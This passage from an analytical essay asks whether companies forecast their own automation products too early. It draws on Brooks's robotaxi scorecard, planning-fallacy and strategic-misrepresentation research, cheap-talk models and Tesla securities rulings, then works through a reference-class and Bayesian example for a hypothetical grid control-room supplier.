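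The models did better than the experts. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* reports that the models' middle estimates were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and that their ranges were much more likely to include it. But both experts and models underestimated progress in almost every technology, even though CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that none of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. *Clean technology cost projections* finds the same problem in more recent work, above all for solar panels and batteries.

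A buyer who halves every promised improvement can make a forecast less accurate. If a solar company forecasts that its costs will fall by 30%, the buyer plans for 15%. If costs then fall by 50%, the discount has raised the error from 20 percentage points to 35, and the buyer would delay a purchase that was already worthwhile.

By contrast, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). A buyer would have been right to discount those forecasts, but even doubling them would have underestimated the cost.

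The kind of product may explain the difference better than the kind of forecaster. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each part of a technology was and how much it had to be adapted to each customer, then used the answers to estimate how fast costs would fall. They did not ask for future costs, which experts predict badly. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the estimated ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

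These studies measure costs rather than arrival dates, so they apply only roughly to roadmaps. Still, a factory can make millions of identical solar panels, while engineers have to fit a signalling system to each railway, so it would be odd to discount forecasts for both equally just because vendors made them.

### Brooks against the executives

The closest thing to a direct comparison of companies' forecasts with an outsider's is in driverless cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them gave dates up to the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Brooks reported that none had come true, even late.

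Brooks has scored his own 2018 forecasts every year since he published them. He predicted the spread of driverless cars better than the executives did. He expected driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo was in only five at the end of that year.

He was too pessimistic about one launch. He forecast that no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He had allowed at least 14 years and it took no more than seven, so the slippage ratio is at most 0.5. On this task, the outsider's error was about as large as Cruise's (a ratio of 2.2), but in the opposite direction.

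Comparing hit rates would favor him because most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than", which is correct if the event happens late or never happens. Someone could score well without being informative by answering "no earlier than 2100" to every question. It is fairer to compare the executives' deadlines with his forecasts that something would happen *by* a given year. He missed one of those when he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026.

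Brooks judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The forecast still counts as right under his rules. If one of the best-known sceptics was too optimistic, then optimism in 2018 extended well beyond vendors.

Scorecards also omit whatever the forecaster never thought to predict. Brooks made no forecast about the launch rate of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote and 582 times eight years later. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same weakness in their own study, and consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

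#### The category for hidden human help

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for cases where a company seems to have delivered what it promised but people are quietly helping the machine. He puts Waymo's taxis in it because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

The category is a sensible guard against changes in definition, since many people in 2017 understood "driverless" to mean that no human would be involved. It also protects Brooks's score, because a scorer using the SAE definition, which allows remote advice at Level 4, would mark his 2032 forecast wrong.

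In mid-2026, Brooks loosened his own standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, letting services with remote helpers count towards his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He then marked that forecast correct about 18 months early, because Waymo would have to quintuple its cities in 2027 to prove him wrong. That seems safe enough, but the same looser standard would make the 2032 forecast a clear miss.

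#### Is he independent?

Brooks has a commercial interest in robotics. He has had ventures in factory and warehouse robots, and he founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In the 2026 update, he contrasts Waymo's use of human helpers with his current company, Robust AI, whose warehouse robots he says need no remote operators. Readers who come to see remote help as a defect may think better of his product.

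His stake in robotaxis is much less direct than that of the executives on his list, so it is reasonable to treat him as an outsider on robotaxis and as a competitor on humanoid robots. He scores his own forecasts, but this matters less than it might because he has left their original wording unchanged and anyone can score them again.

Waymo and the sceptic Brooks agreed on a short-range forecast. Waymo said it would expand from five major American cities to ten in 2026, and Brooks, who credits the company with keeping such promises, believed it would. Waymo had passed ten by September.

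### How much of the gap is left?

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to isolate a supplier effect. Suppose the eight carmakers and ride companies that made well-known promises between 2015 and 2018 each had the average forecaster's 38% chance of success. The chance that all eight would miss is 0.62^8, or about 2%. The scoring rule doesn't make this comparison unfair, because none of the eight promises came true as worded even with a timing margin of 30% of its horizon.

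The 2% figure would be strong evidence that the companies did worse than average if the eight promises were a fair sample and independent of one another. They are not a fair sample, and the companies shared the same mistaken belief about how soon the software would be ready. If they all made that one mistake together, the eight promises are closer to a single test, which an average forecaster would fail 62% of the time. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between those two figures, probably closer to 62%.

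Other records are also evidence against interested parties being much worse forecasters in general. The robot makers' trade body has forecast both too high and too low, AI developers have forecast well up to a year ahead, and independent forecasters have been too cautious about both AI and driverless mining trucks.

Financial forecasts offer little evidence on this question. Mullins cites a 1976 study by Lorek, McDonald and Patz among work showing that quantitative methods are more accurate. The study compared managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings with statistical forecasts, so it doesn't show that outside analysts would have forecast better than the managers.

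There is moderate remaining evidence that suppliers are worse than independent forecasters at predicting, several years ahead, when their own new products will launch and how widely they will spread. There is little sign of this for dates less than a year away. The long-range gap could be large for some companies, and Musk's record suggests it is, but he is persistently optimistic and his record alone can't represent all suppliers.

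A better test would compare forecasts of the same event made on the same day by a company and an outsider. Kott and Perconti had some of the data for a looser test, since their 81 forecasts came from US Army officers, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a news magazine and a novelist, among others. They declined to compare the forecasters, partly because a novelist writes to entertain and partly because they had removed the caveats that some of the others attached to their forecasts.

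## Why would interested parties forecast too early?

A supplier may forecast too early because it misjudges its own work, or because an early date helps it sell, raise money or hold off a rival. Both probably happen, often in the same company. The difference matters because a buyer can try to get the truth out of a supplier that knows it, but can't get a better date from one that has misjudged the work.

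*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) calls these two explanations delusion and deception. Managers usually blame bad luck instead, but luck should help about as many projects as it hurts, and the article cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten went over budget.

### Honest error

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that most similar tasks ran late.

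Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students to predict realistically when they would finish a year-long thesis. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished later than they had predicted. Their slippage ratio was about 1.7 (55 ÷ 33), worse than the truck company Aurora's ratio for its first launch date. The students had nothing to sell, and they made their predictions towards the end of the year, when they had presumably done most of the work.

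The usual explanation is that people take an "inside view": they imagine each step of their own plan going well, without asking how long such projects normally take. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that none of them slips is only 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Elon Musk may have made this kind of mistake about driverless Teslas. Tesla told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", according to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Flyvbjerg and colleagues list extending current trends among the habits of the inside view. Trend-based forecasts did well for solar panels, but those trends had run for years and the forecasters measured them the same way throughout. Software that improves quickly on ordinary roads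 may improve much more slowly on the rare events a car must handle before it can do without a driver.

A published date can also distort later estimates. Researchers once sent experienced estate agents to value a house and varied the listing price they were given by up to 11% in either direction. The agents' valuations moved with the listing price, though they insisted they had ignored it. An engineer asked whether the chief executive's date of 2021 is realistic will probably start from 2021 and adjust too little.

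Companies make such errors with their own money too. The RAND Corporation studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M and du Pont, and found that they cost more than twice the first estimates to build. Managers kept underestimating the remaining cost at every later stage. A year after opening, about half of the plants were producing less than 75% of what their designers intended. This looks more like honest error than a sales pitch, but managers compete for their company's budget, so some of them may have known their estimates were too low.

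Buyers can end up with dates that are too early even if every supplier is honest and unbiased. Suppose five suppliers each estimate a job that will really take 48 months, and their errors are random, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The earliest of the five estimates will average about 34 months, so a buyer who picks the supplier with the earliest date should expect a slippage ratio of about 1.4.

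### Deliberate misstatement

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs and risks, or overstating benefits, to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls it lying. His *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes optimism bias, by contrast, as self-deception.

The Sydney Opera House is one of the few cases in which someone close to the project described the deception. The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the final cost was 102 million, about 15 times as much. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said that politicians had published an eighth of the real budget to win approval. If so, the real budget was about 56 million, and politics would account for a factor of eight in the overrun and ordinary error for a factor of 1.8. Utzon was defending his father's reputation, so this split may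 understate the architect's share.

Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, is closer to a supplier with a roadmap. When it sold shares to the public in 1987, it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. But the share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns became known, so anyone who sold before then gained from the low estimate. That is a motive for forecasting low, but it doesn't prove that anyone set the 10% figure dishonestly.

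Large samples don't show whether forecasters are too optimistic or lying, either. Across 44 urban rail projects, construction cost 45% more than forecast on average, and about half the expected passengers came. Both errors made the projects look better than they were, and either optimism or lying could cause that.

Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism from deliberate misrepresentation by looking at the pressure on the forecaster. He proposes that bias in small projects, which top managers ignore, comes mainly from optimism. In big projects of great political or commercial importance, he expects misrepresentation to dominate, with some optimism mixed in. These are propositions about incentives, and proving intent in any one case still requires letters, interviews or an admission like Utzon's.

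*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) argues that the same problems affect IT systems, power plants and weapons, so its argument ought to cover automation too. A carmaker's promised driverless fleet, for example, is a large project that gets plenty of attention from senior executives. But a politician can announce a budget and leave office before the building opens, whereas a supplier usually has to deal with the same customers after the promised date has passed. Deliberate misstatement should therefore be somewhat rarer in roadmaps than in public works, unless the supplier needs to raise money before that date.

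### What a biased speaker can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when a listener knows that the speaker is biased. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't and sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Talk is "cheap" in the sense that a false message is no harder to send than a true one.

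Suppose a number between 0 (far off) and 1 (imminent) measures how close a product is, with every value equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, while the speaker wants the listener's estimate to exceed the true value by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. If the listener believed exact numbers, a speaker who knew the true value was 0.40 would announce 0.40 + *b*. The listener would learn to subtract *b*, the speaker would add more, and exact numbers would no longer be informative.

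Broad messages can survive this. Say the speaker only reports which of several ranges contains the truth, and the listener guesses the middle of that range. The messages are credible if a speaker whose truth falls exactly on the border between two ranges doesn't care which one to report. This happens when the speaker's preferred estimate, the border plus *b*, is halfway between the two middles. Working through the algebra gives a simple rule:

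width of each range = width of the range below it + 4*b*

If *n* ranges together cover 0 to 1, the lowest has a width of 1/*n* − 2*b*(*n* − 1). This width must be positive, which limits how many messages the speaker can use. With *b* = 0.05, three messages give the lowest range a width of 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13. Four would make the width negative, so the speaker can use at most three.

| Message | Range of the truth | Listener's estimate |
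|---|---|---|
| "Far off" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "In a while" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Soon" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

"Soon" is the least informative message because it covers more than half of all cases, from products barely past the midpoint to products ready to ship. "Far off" is four times as precise, and the listener can believe it because a speaker who wants to sound early would not say it about a product that was nearly ready. A buyer should therefore take a supplier's admission of difficulty more seriously than its optimism.

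Biased talk can still be useful. Without any message, the listener's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.29, and with these three messages it falls to 0.13. But the number of messages the speaker can use shrinks as the bias grows, and at *b* = 0.25 or more there is only one, so the listener learns nothing. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes with a similar derivation, that talk may convey nothing even when the bias is small, because a listener who expects meaningless messages ignores them, and the speaker then has no reason to be careful.

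Dean also notes that the choice of words doesn't matter, and that the speaker could use the names of football teams instead. If a company always says "next year", its customers can learn that it means "some day".

In Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners are never fooled on average, so it explains why suppliers' dates carry little information but not why cities, parts makers and shareholders believed them. Real listeners don't know how biased the supplier is, and some don't allow for bias at all. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the truth. A chief executive who has fallen for the planning fallacy believes the early date, so a listener who corrects only for the sales motive will still expect the product too early.

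An inaccurate roadmap can also hurt the vendor. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, cite research on 101 firms that missed their launch dates, which found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines situations in which a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. Suppliers can also make a claim credible by risking something on it, such as a deposit.

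A roadmap also reaches customers, investors, workers and rivals at the same time. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several listeners. If a supplier wanted investors to think a robot was close and its workers to think it was far away, and cared about both equally, the two biases would cancel in a public statement, and the supplier could be more honest in public than in private with either group. Most suppliers probably care more about investors and customers, so their public forecasts would still tend to be too early.

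### Claims that someone can check

Suppliers have less room to mislead when outsiders can verify what they disclose. Economic models of this situation assume that a company can withhold information but can't lie. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used such a model to study when a decision-maker can rely on interested parties, and found two safeguards. One is a sceptical decision-maker, who assumes the worst about anything a company leaves out. The other is competition between parties with opposed interests, which can bring out the truth even if the decision-maker isn't sophisticated.

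Scepticism works by giving suppliers a reason to publish their figures. Suppose five suppliers have machines that run for 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 hours between human interventions. If none publishes its figure, a buyer assumes the average, 70, so the two best suppliers gain by publishing theirs. The buyer then assumes an average of 60 for the other three, so the supplier with 70 hours publishes too. The one with 60 follows for the same reason, and the buyer can work out that the last silent supplier has the worst machine.

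Companies in automation have opposed interests less often than it seems. Robotaxi companies compete for passengers, but in 2016 they all gained if investors believed driverless cars were close, so none had much reason to dispute the others' timelines. Europe's railways and their signalling suppliers, who disagreed publicly about the 2030 deadline, come closer to having opposed interests.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others lean the opposite way. Gathering evidence takes resources, and each expert may gather less when others are also gathering it.

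These models are hard to apply to roadmaps, mainly because nobody can verify a date in advance. Buyers can check how often a machine needs help today, or whether a customer has paid for it, but not whether it will work in 2028. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a company may hide good results from its rivals as well as bad results from its customers. The disclosure models therefore suit the evidence behind a date, but the date itself is better modeled as cheap talk.

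### Products announced and not delivered

"Vaporware" is the software industry's word for products that companies announce long before they exist. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. Wu and colleagues report that 47% of them arrived more than three months late, and that large firms were less likely to be that late.

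Wu and colleagues surveyed marketing managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, and 113 described their latest pre-announced product. About 70% of these products were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks and at most a year. These delays are much shorter than those of driverless cars. But the managers were describing their own companies' products, and only 16% of those contacted replied, so the true record could be worse.

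Delays were longer when a company had announced the product to pre-empt a competitor or respond to one, as the strategic explanation predicts. Customers who expect a better product next year may put off buying a rival's product today, which benefits the announcer even if its own product is late. Wu and colleagues mention that IBM's announcement of a disk-drive system flattened the sales of EMC, then the industry leader.

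Poor coordination between departments, which can make a forecast too early without any intent to mislead, had the clearest statistical link with delay. Monarch Computer, for example, promised its textile customers a new knitting machine in six months. Its director of software development said it "didn't even occur to" the sales side that the software might be hard to write in that time. More innovative products were also later, probably because nobody could foresee all the problems.

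A company that expects to be punished for delays has more reason to be on time. Dominant firms and those with powerful partners had shorter delays, though the evidence for both links is weaker. A telecom operator or a railway that buys from only a few suppliers might have this kind of power, but a robotaxi passenger doesn't.

#### Can an optimistic date help a technology arrive?

Defenders of bold roadmaps argue that shared expectations help to get a technology built. Dean's lecture notes give an example. A group of villagers will catch something only if all of them hunt, and each privately knows how much effort hunting would take. Without discussion nobody goes, because each doubts that everyone else will. If they first announce "yes" or "no", which takes little effort, each learns what the others are planning. They can then hunt whenever everyone says yes, and all of them are better off.

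Wu and colleagues describe partners who develop products in parallel, relying on the date and features a supplier has announced. If everyone waited for the finished product before starting, the whole system would arrive later. Europe's slow move to common train control showed that automation has similar problems.

However, villagers who are unwilling to hunt gain nothing by saying yes. A supplier can gain from falsely saying yes, because its partners' investments make its product more valuable while it can still withdraw. When an operating system is late, the companies writing software for it may have to make their budgets last 6 to 18 months longer or abandon projects. DigiNet, which resold Sun Microsystems' products, closed partly because Sun's Java programming language didn't do what was promised in time. The coordination argument is convincing when the announcer has committed its own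 money, but much weaker when its partners bear most of the risk.

### What American law allows

American securities law gives suppliers a lot of protection when they publish optimistic dates. A 1995 statute gives listed companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. Investors who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company attached meaningful cautionary language, or if they can't show that the speaker knew the statement was false.

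Tesla has defended its forecasts in court more than once. In one case, shareholders sued after the company missed its 2017 production target for the Model 3. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2021). The warnings attached to the targets were enough to protect the company, even though the investors alleged that people inside Tesla had doubted the targets.

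The main case about self-driving is *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, which shareholders filed in California over statements made between 2019 and 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed it on 30 September 2024. She treated Musk's dates as forward-looking statements under the safe harbor, and they failed as grounds for a suit because Tesla had attached warnings, or because the investors had not shown that Musk knew the dates were false. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's bulletin that also covers the Tesla case, explains that she applied the word "puffery", meaning talk too vague for any investor to rely on, to claims such as "absurdly safe" and "superhuman". Accounts of the ruling sometimes give the impression that she applied it to the dates.

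Investors had witnesses who said Tesla's Autopilot department knew Musk's statements were "exaggerations", but the judge found this too vague. The investors also pointed out that Musk had made nearly $34 billion by selling shares during the period. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the judge did not accept this as proof that he was cashing in at other shareholders' expense.

The investors lost again on 2 December 2025, when three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal. The judges relied less on the safe harbor than on whether Musk believed his forecasts. They wrote that at least four of his eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown he didn't honestly believe them. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer also made fraud harder to infer. The panel thought Musk's need for cash to buy Twitter could explain his share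 sales, and noted that he had sold after the bad news came out. Its decision is not a binding precedent. The panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

A similar suit is under way in Texas. CFO Dive reports that it covers people who bought Tesla shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day the company opened its taxi service in Austin. Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al* records that Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit in April 2026, arguing that the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California.

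Few of Musk's forecasts came true, so these decisions don't mean that the forecasts were reasonable. Investors had to show that he was dishonest, and an optimist can be sincerely wrong for ten years. The law therefore does little to discourage the planning fallacy, and a company faces less legal risk if its leader believes the early date than if the leader privately doubts it.

A supplier that wants to impress investors takes less legal risk by predicting what a product will do than by claiming the product can already do it. In a suit over GM's driverless-car subsidiary Cruise, a Michigan judge at first let one group of claims continue, over statements that the technology was advanced enough to run a robotaxi business that earned money. The judge dismissed those claims against GM in February 2026, but only because GM and its officers had not made the statements themselves, according to *GM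 Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, GM's lawyers.

Tesla customers have also had trouble suing over the company's self-driving claims. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let owners in California sue as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore their class action (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

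### When a late date pays

Some incentives lead to cautious forecasts instead. Listed companies often forecast their sales and profit for the next quarter or year, and investors tend to reward those that beat the forecast, so managers have a reason to set it a little low. A supplier might similarly announce a later product date than it expects to meet if it thought customers would remember a missed deadline longer than an ambitious one.

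Announcing early can also hurt a company's current sales. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too soon, customers stopped buying the existing one, and the company filed for bankruptcy. *Vaporware, suddenware, and trueware* (Ofek and Ergin Turut, 2013) models a company that can bluff about a new product to deter a rival, tell the truth, or say nothing. When the company is good at predicting the market and has little to gain from stirring up demand early, it keeps quiet even about products it plans to build, but it announces them truthfully when it has a lot to gain. In the model, the company may tell the truth even if bluffing carries no later penalty.

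Unlike a product with a cautious release date, a product released without warning leaves no forecast to score, so a review that collects only public dates will miss some of the suppliers' best work.

A company can also want automation to sound far off, as Amazon may have when it discussed fully automated warehouses. In Crawford and Sobel's model, reversing the speaker's bias makes "far off" the vague message and "soon" the one to believe. A listener therefore has to know what a company wants from a particular audience, as well as what it sells.

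Suppliers seldom seem to set deliberately cautious dates for their technology. If they often did, some products would arrive in half the promised time. The best slippage ratios among the suppliers and AI developers were about 0.9, and the forecasts that proved far too cautious came from outsiders. Financial guidance differs from technology dates mainly in its horizon. Investors check guidance within months, so a miss soon embarrasses the company. A date five years away can attract money and customers long before anyone can check it, and the executive who gave it may have left by then.

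## How can a forecaster turn a supplier's date into a probability?

A forecaster can start from how late similar promises were, then adjust for what this supplier has said, done and put at risk. Suppose that in December 2026 a supplier announces that its software will run a power-grid control room without operators by December 2028. Control-room operators watch the flow of electricity, switch lines in and out of service and send crews to faults. The supplier is invented and many of the numbers below are illustrative, but the same steps apply to a real announcement.

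### Step 1: Fix the wording

The announcement could mean that the software will run a control room for one quiet night as a test (capability), that a utility will pay for it and rely on it every day (launch), or that most utilities will use it (spread). The room might serve one town or balance a whole country's supply. "Without operators" might also mean that the operators have moved to another building.

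It helps to write down a lenient version and a strict one:

- **On-call version:** by 31 December 2028, a paying utility has run one local control room for 90 days with nobody on shift. An engineer on call may step in up to five times a month.
- **Strict version:** the same, except that nobody gives or approves a command at any point in the 90 days.

In both versions the utility's regulator uses the log of commands to decide whether the forecast came true, because a supplier that judges its own forecast can choose a convenient definition afterwards. The forecaster should also check whether the law requires a qualified person on shift. If it does, the forecast depends partly on how soon the law will change.

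### Step 2: Find similar cases

In reference class forecasting, a forecaster predicts a project's outcome from what happened to similar past projects and ignores the details of the plan. The method grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, work out the spread of their results, and place the new project within that spread.

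Kahneman tells of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, a slippage ratio of between 3.2 and 5.3. The expert had known this history but hadn't used it in his own estimate.

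A forecaster needs to know the spread of past overruns as well as the average. Among 172 finished road projects, 40% went over budget by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A road builder willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore add 32% to the estimate, and one willing to accept more risk can add less.

The method has done well in most tests. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles. In a study of 420 public building projects in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate cost forecasts before detailed design, but statistical models did better afterwards. Another study found that it beat two standard techniques only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. It didn't improve the estimates for a Danish megaproject, and Iceland's road authority had little need of it because the authority's own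 forecasts were already good.

Most of this evidence is about construction costs, so applying the method to launch dates for new technology is an extrapolation. Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find when the technology itself is new.

#### Counting what has not happened yet

The cases already scored provide a rough reference class for forecasts of control-room automation. It includes each company's first forecast, made at least a year ahead, that a machine would do a job in real service without the person who normally does it. This excludes Lyft's forecast, which was about how widely the technology would be used, Renault-Nissan's, which was too vague, and Waymo's, which it made only seven months ahead. It also excludes telecom networks, because Level 4 on their scale keeps people involved.

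In six of the ten remaining cases, the promised system arrived: Agility's warehouse robot, Aurora's and Caterpillar's trucks, Rio Tinto's trains, and Cruise's and Tesla's taxis. The table below gives their ratios. The other four systems have not arrived, and their ratios are at least 1.9 each for BMW's and Ford's cars, at least 2.2 for Uber's fleet and at least 4.1 for Volvo's cars.

Survival analysis can use all ten forecasts. Medical researchers developed it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, when they know only that those patients lived at least until the trial ended. In the same way, Ford's forecast counts as "not arrived" up to a ratio of 1.9 and then leaves the calculation, because its outcome beyond that ratio is unknown. This calculation is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

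| Slippage ratio | Cases still waiting just before | Which one arrived | Estimated share arrived | Equivalent date for the control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | Agility | 10% | December 2028 |
| 1.5 | 9 | Aurora | 20% | December 2029 |
| 2.0 | 6 | Caterpillar | 33% | December 2030 |
| 2.1 | 5 | Rio Tinto | 47% | Early 2031 |
| 2.2 | 4 | Cruise | 60% | Spring 2031 |
| 4.0 | 2 | Tesla | 80% | December 2034 |

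Each row multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction that did not arrive at that point. After Aurora, 80% were still waiting. BMW and Ford then left the calculation, so Caterpillar was one of the six remaining when it arrived, and the share still waiting fell to 80% × 5/6, or 67%. The control room therefore has a 50% chance of arriving by spring 2031. A utility that wanted to be 80% sure of having the new control room before closing its old one would have to plan for the end of 2034.

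Leaving out the four unresolved cases would suggest that every such system arrives by a ratio of 4.0. The estimate in the table is probably too optimistic as well, because it assumes that cases that drop out had the same prospects as the others. Ford and Uber gave up, and if their forecasts are counted as never coming true, the share that has arrived by a ratio of 4.0 falls from 80% to 66%.

Only one of the ten arrived on time, which suggests a starting probability of 10%. But famous failures are over-represented among the ten. Fye and colleagues' retrospective study found a success rate of 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, though it also counted events that came slightly late as successes. A starting figure of 20% lies between the two, closer to 10% because the ten cases are more similar.

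### Step 3: Update on what the supplier says and does

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should move a probability. The forecaster estimates how often the evidence would appear if the supplier were going to be on time, and how often if it were going to be late. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of on-time delivery by this ratio gives the new odds.

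A starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose suppliers announce their date confidently in 90% of the cases that turn out on time and in 60% of those that turn out late. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so a confident announcement raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

Now suppose the supplier signs a contract to pay the utility's operators for every month it is late. Signing is a costly signal because a supplier that privately expected to be late would expect to pay, whereas an announcement carries no such penalty. If 60% of on-time suppliers would sign and only 15% of late ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. Signing therefore raises the odds of on-time delivery from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%.

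The same sums are easier to follow with 100 imaginary suppliers, 20 of which will be on time:

| | On time | Late or never | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Announce confidently | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Sign the penalty contract | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Refuse to sign it | 8 | 68 | 11% |

Asking for a penalty clause is therefore useful even if the supplier says no, since a refusal cuts the probability almost by half.

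These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for automation suppliers. The probability depends heavily on the share of late suppliers that would sign. If 30% would sign, perhaps because their managers believe the date, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 33%. A large buyer could estimate these percentages from its own old contracts.

Two kinds of double counting can inflate the result. Suppliers that sign a penalty clause nearly always announce the date confidently too, so multiplying 4 by 1.5 would count much of the evidence twice. The reference class also includes only companies that announced a date, so its record already reflects the announcement. Confidence should raise the probability only if confident suppliers do better than hesitant ones. Elon Musk's confident forecasts, for example, did no better than his others.

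### Step 4: Adjust only for real differences

Most suppliers think their project is special. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting the forecast can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove, and that any adjustment needs strong evidence that the project is better or worse than earlier ones. In Kahneman's story, the curriculum expert thought his own team slightly below average, yet the team kept to its plan.

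One test is whether the companies in the class had the same advantage when they made their forecasts. Caterpillar already had working driverless trucks and was still late, so a prototype should earn the control-room supplier no credit. Other signs are more informative:

- A customer already pays for the same service without operators. None of the ten companies had reached this stage when it made its forecast.
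- People have to help less often for each unit of work. Waymo's flat rate of remote assistance in California would not count.
- The supplier relies on the system itself, as AT&T and the AI developers did. Software companies seldom own a power grid, so the closest equivalent is a utility that helped to build the system and has closed its old control room.
- The date is less than about a year away. A supplier that repeats its date in early 2028 deserves much more belief than it does now.

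A recent speed-up from AI is the hardest sign to weigh, because it shortens only part of the work. Based on the reference class, the project has even odds of finishing within about 53 months of the announcement. If half of that time goes on writing and testing software, and AI now doubles the speed of that half, the total falls to about 40 months, which means spring 2030. Even if the software took no time, the other half would last more than 26 months and miss the deadline. The split is a guess, and software may take more than half, since it caused most of the delay to Rio Tinto's trains. The forecaster should ask the supplier which tasks remain and which of them AI can speed up.

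Suppose the control-room supplier has signed the penalty contract, so the probability is 50%. It also has a paid trial at a small utility, where staff now step in 10 times a month, down from 30 a year ago. The trial is good evidence, but it partly overlaps with the contract, because a supplier willing to sign is also more likely to have a trial. Multiplying the odds by a modest 1.5 therefore seems reasonable, which raises the probability of the on-call version to 60%.

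The strict version looks far less likely. If the need for help keeps falling by two-thirds a year, staff will still step in about 1.1 times a month in December 2028, or 3.3 times in 90 days. If those interventions are independent, the chance of none in 90 days is e^(−3.3), about 4%. The wording chosen in Step 1 therefore changes the probability more than the penalty contract does.

### Objections

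#### The class is small and someone chose it

With one success in ten cases, the true on-time rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The observed rate would also be easy to change by choosing different cases. Removing Agility, whose robot had a fairly easy job, would cut it to zero.

Larger classes don't fully solve this. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which more specific classes improved accuracy but made the results less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects. Some kinds of project are so rare that no adequate class exists.

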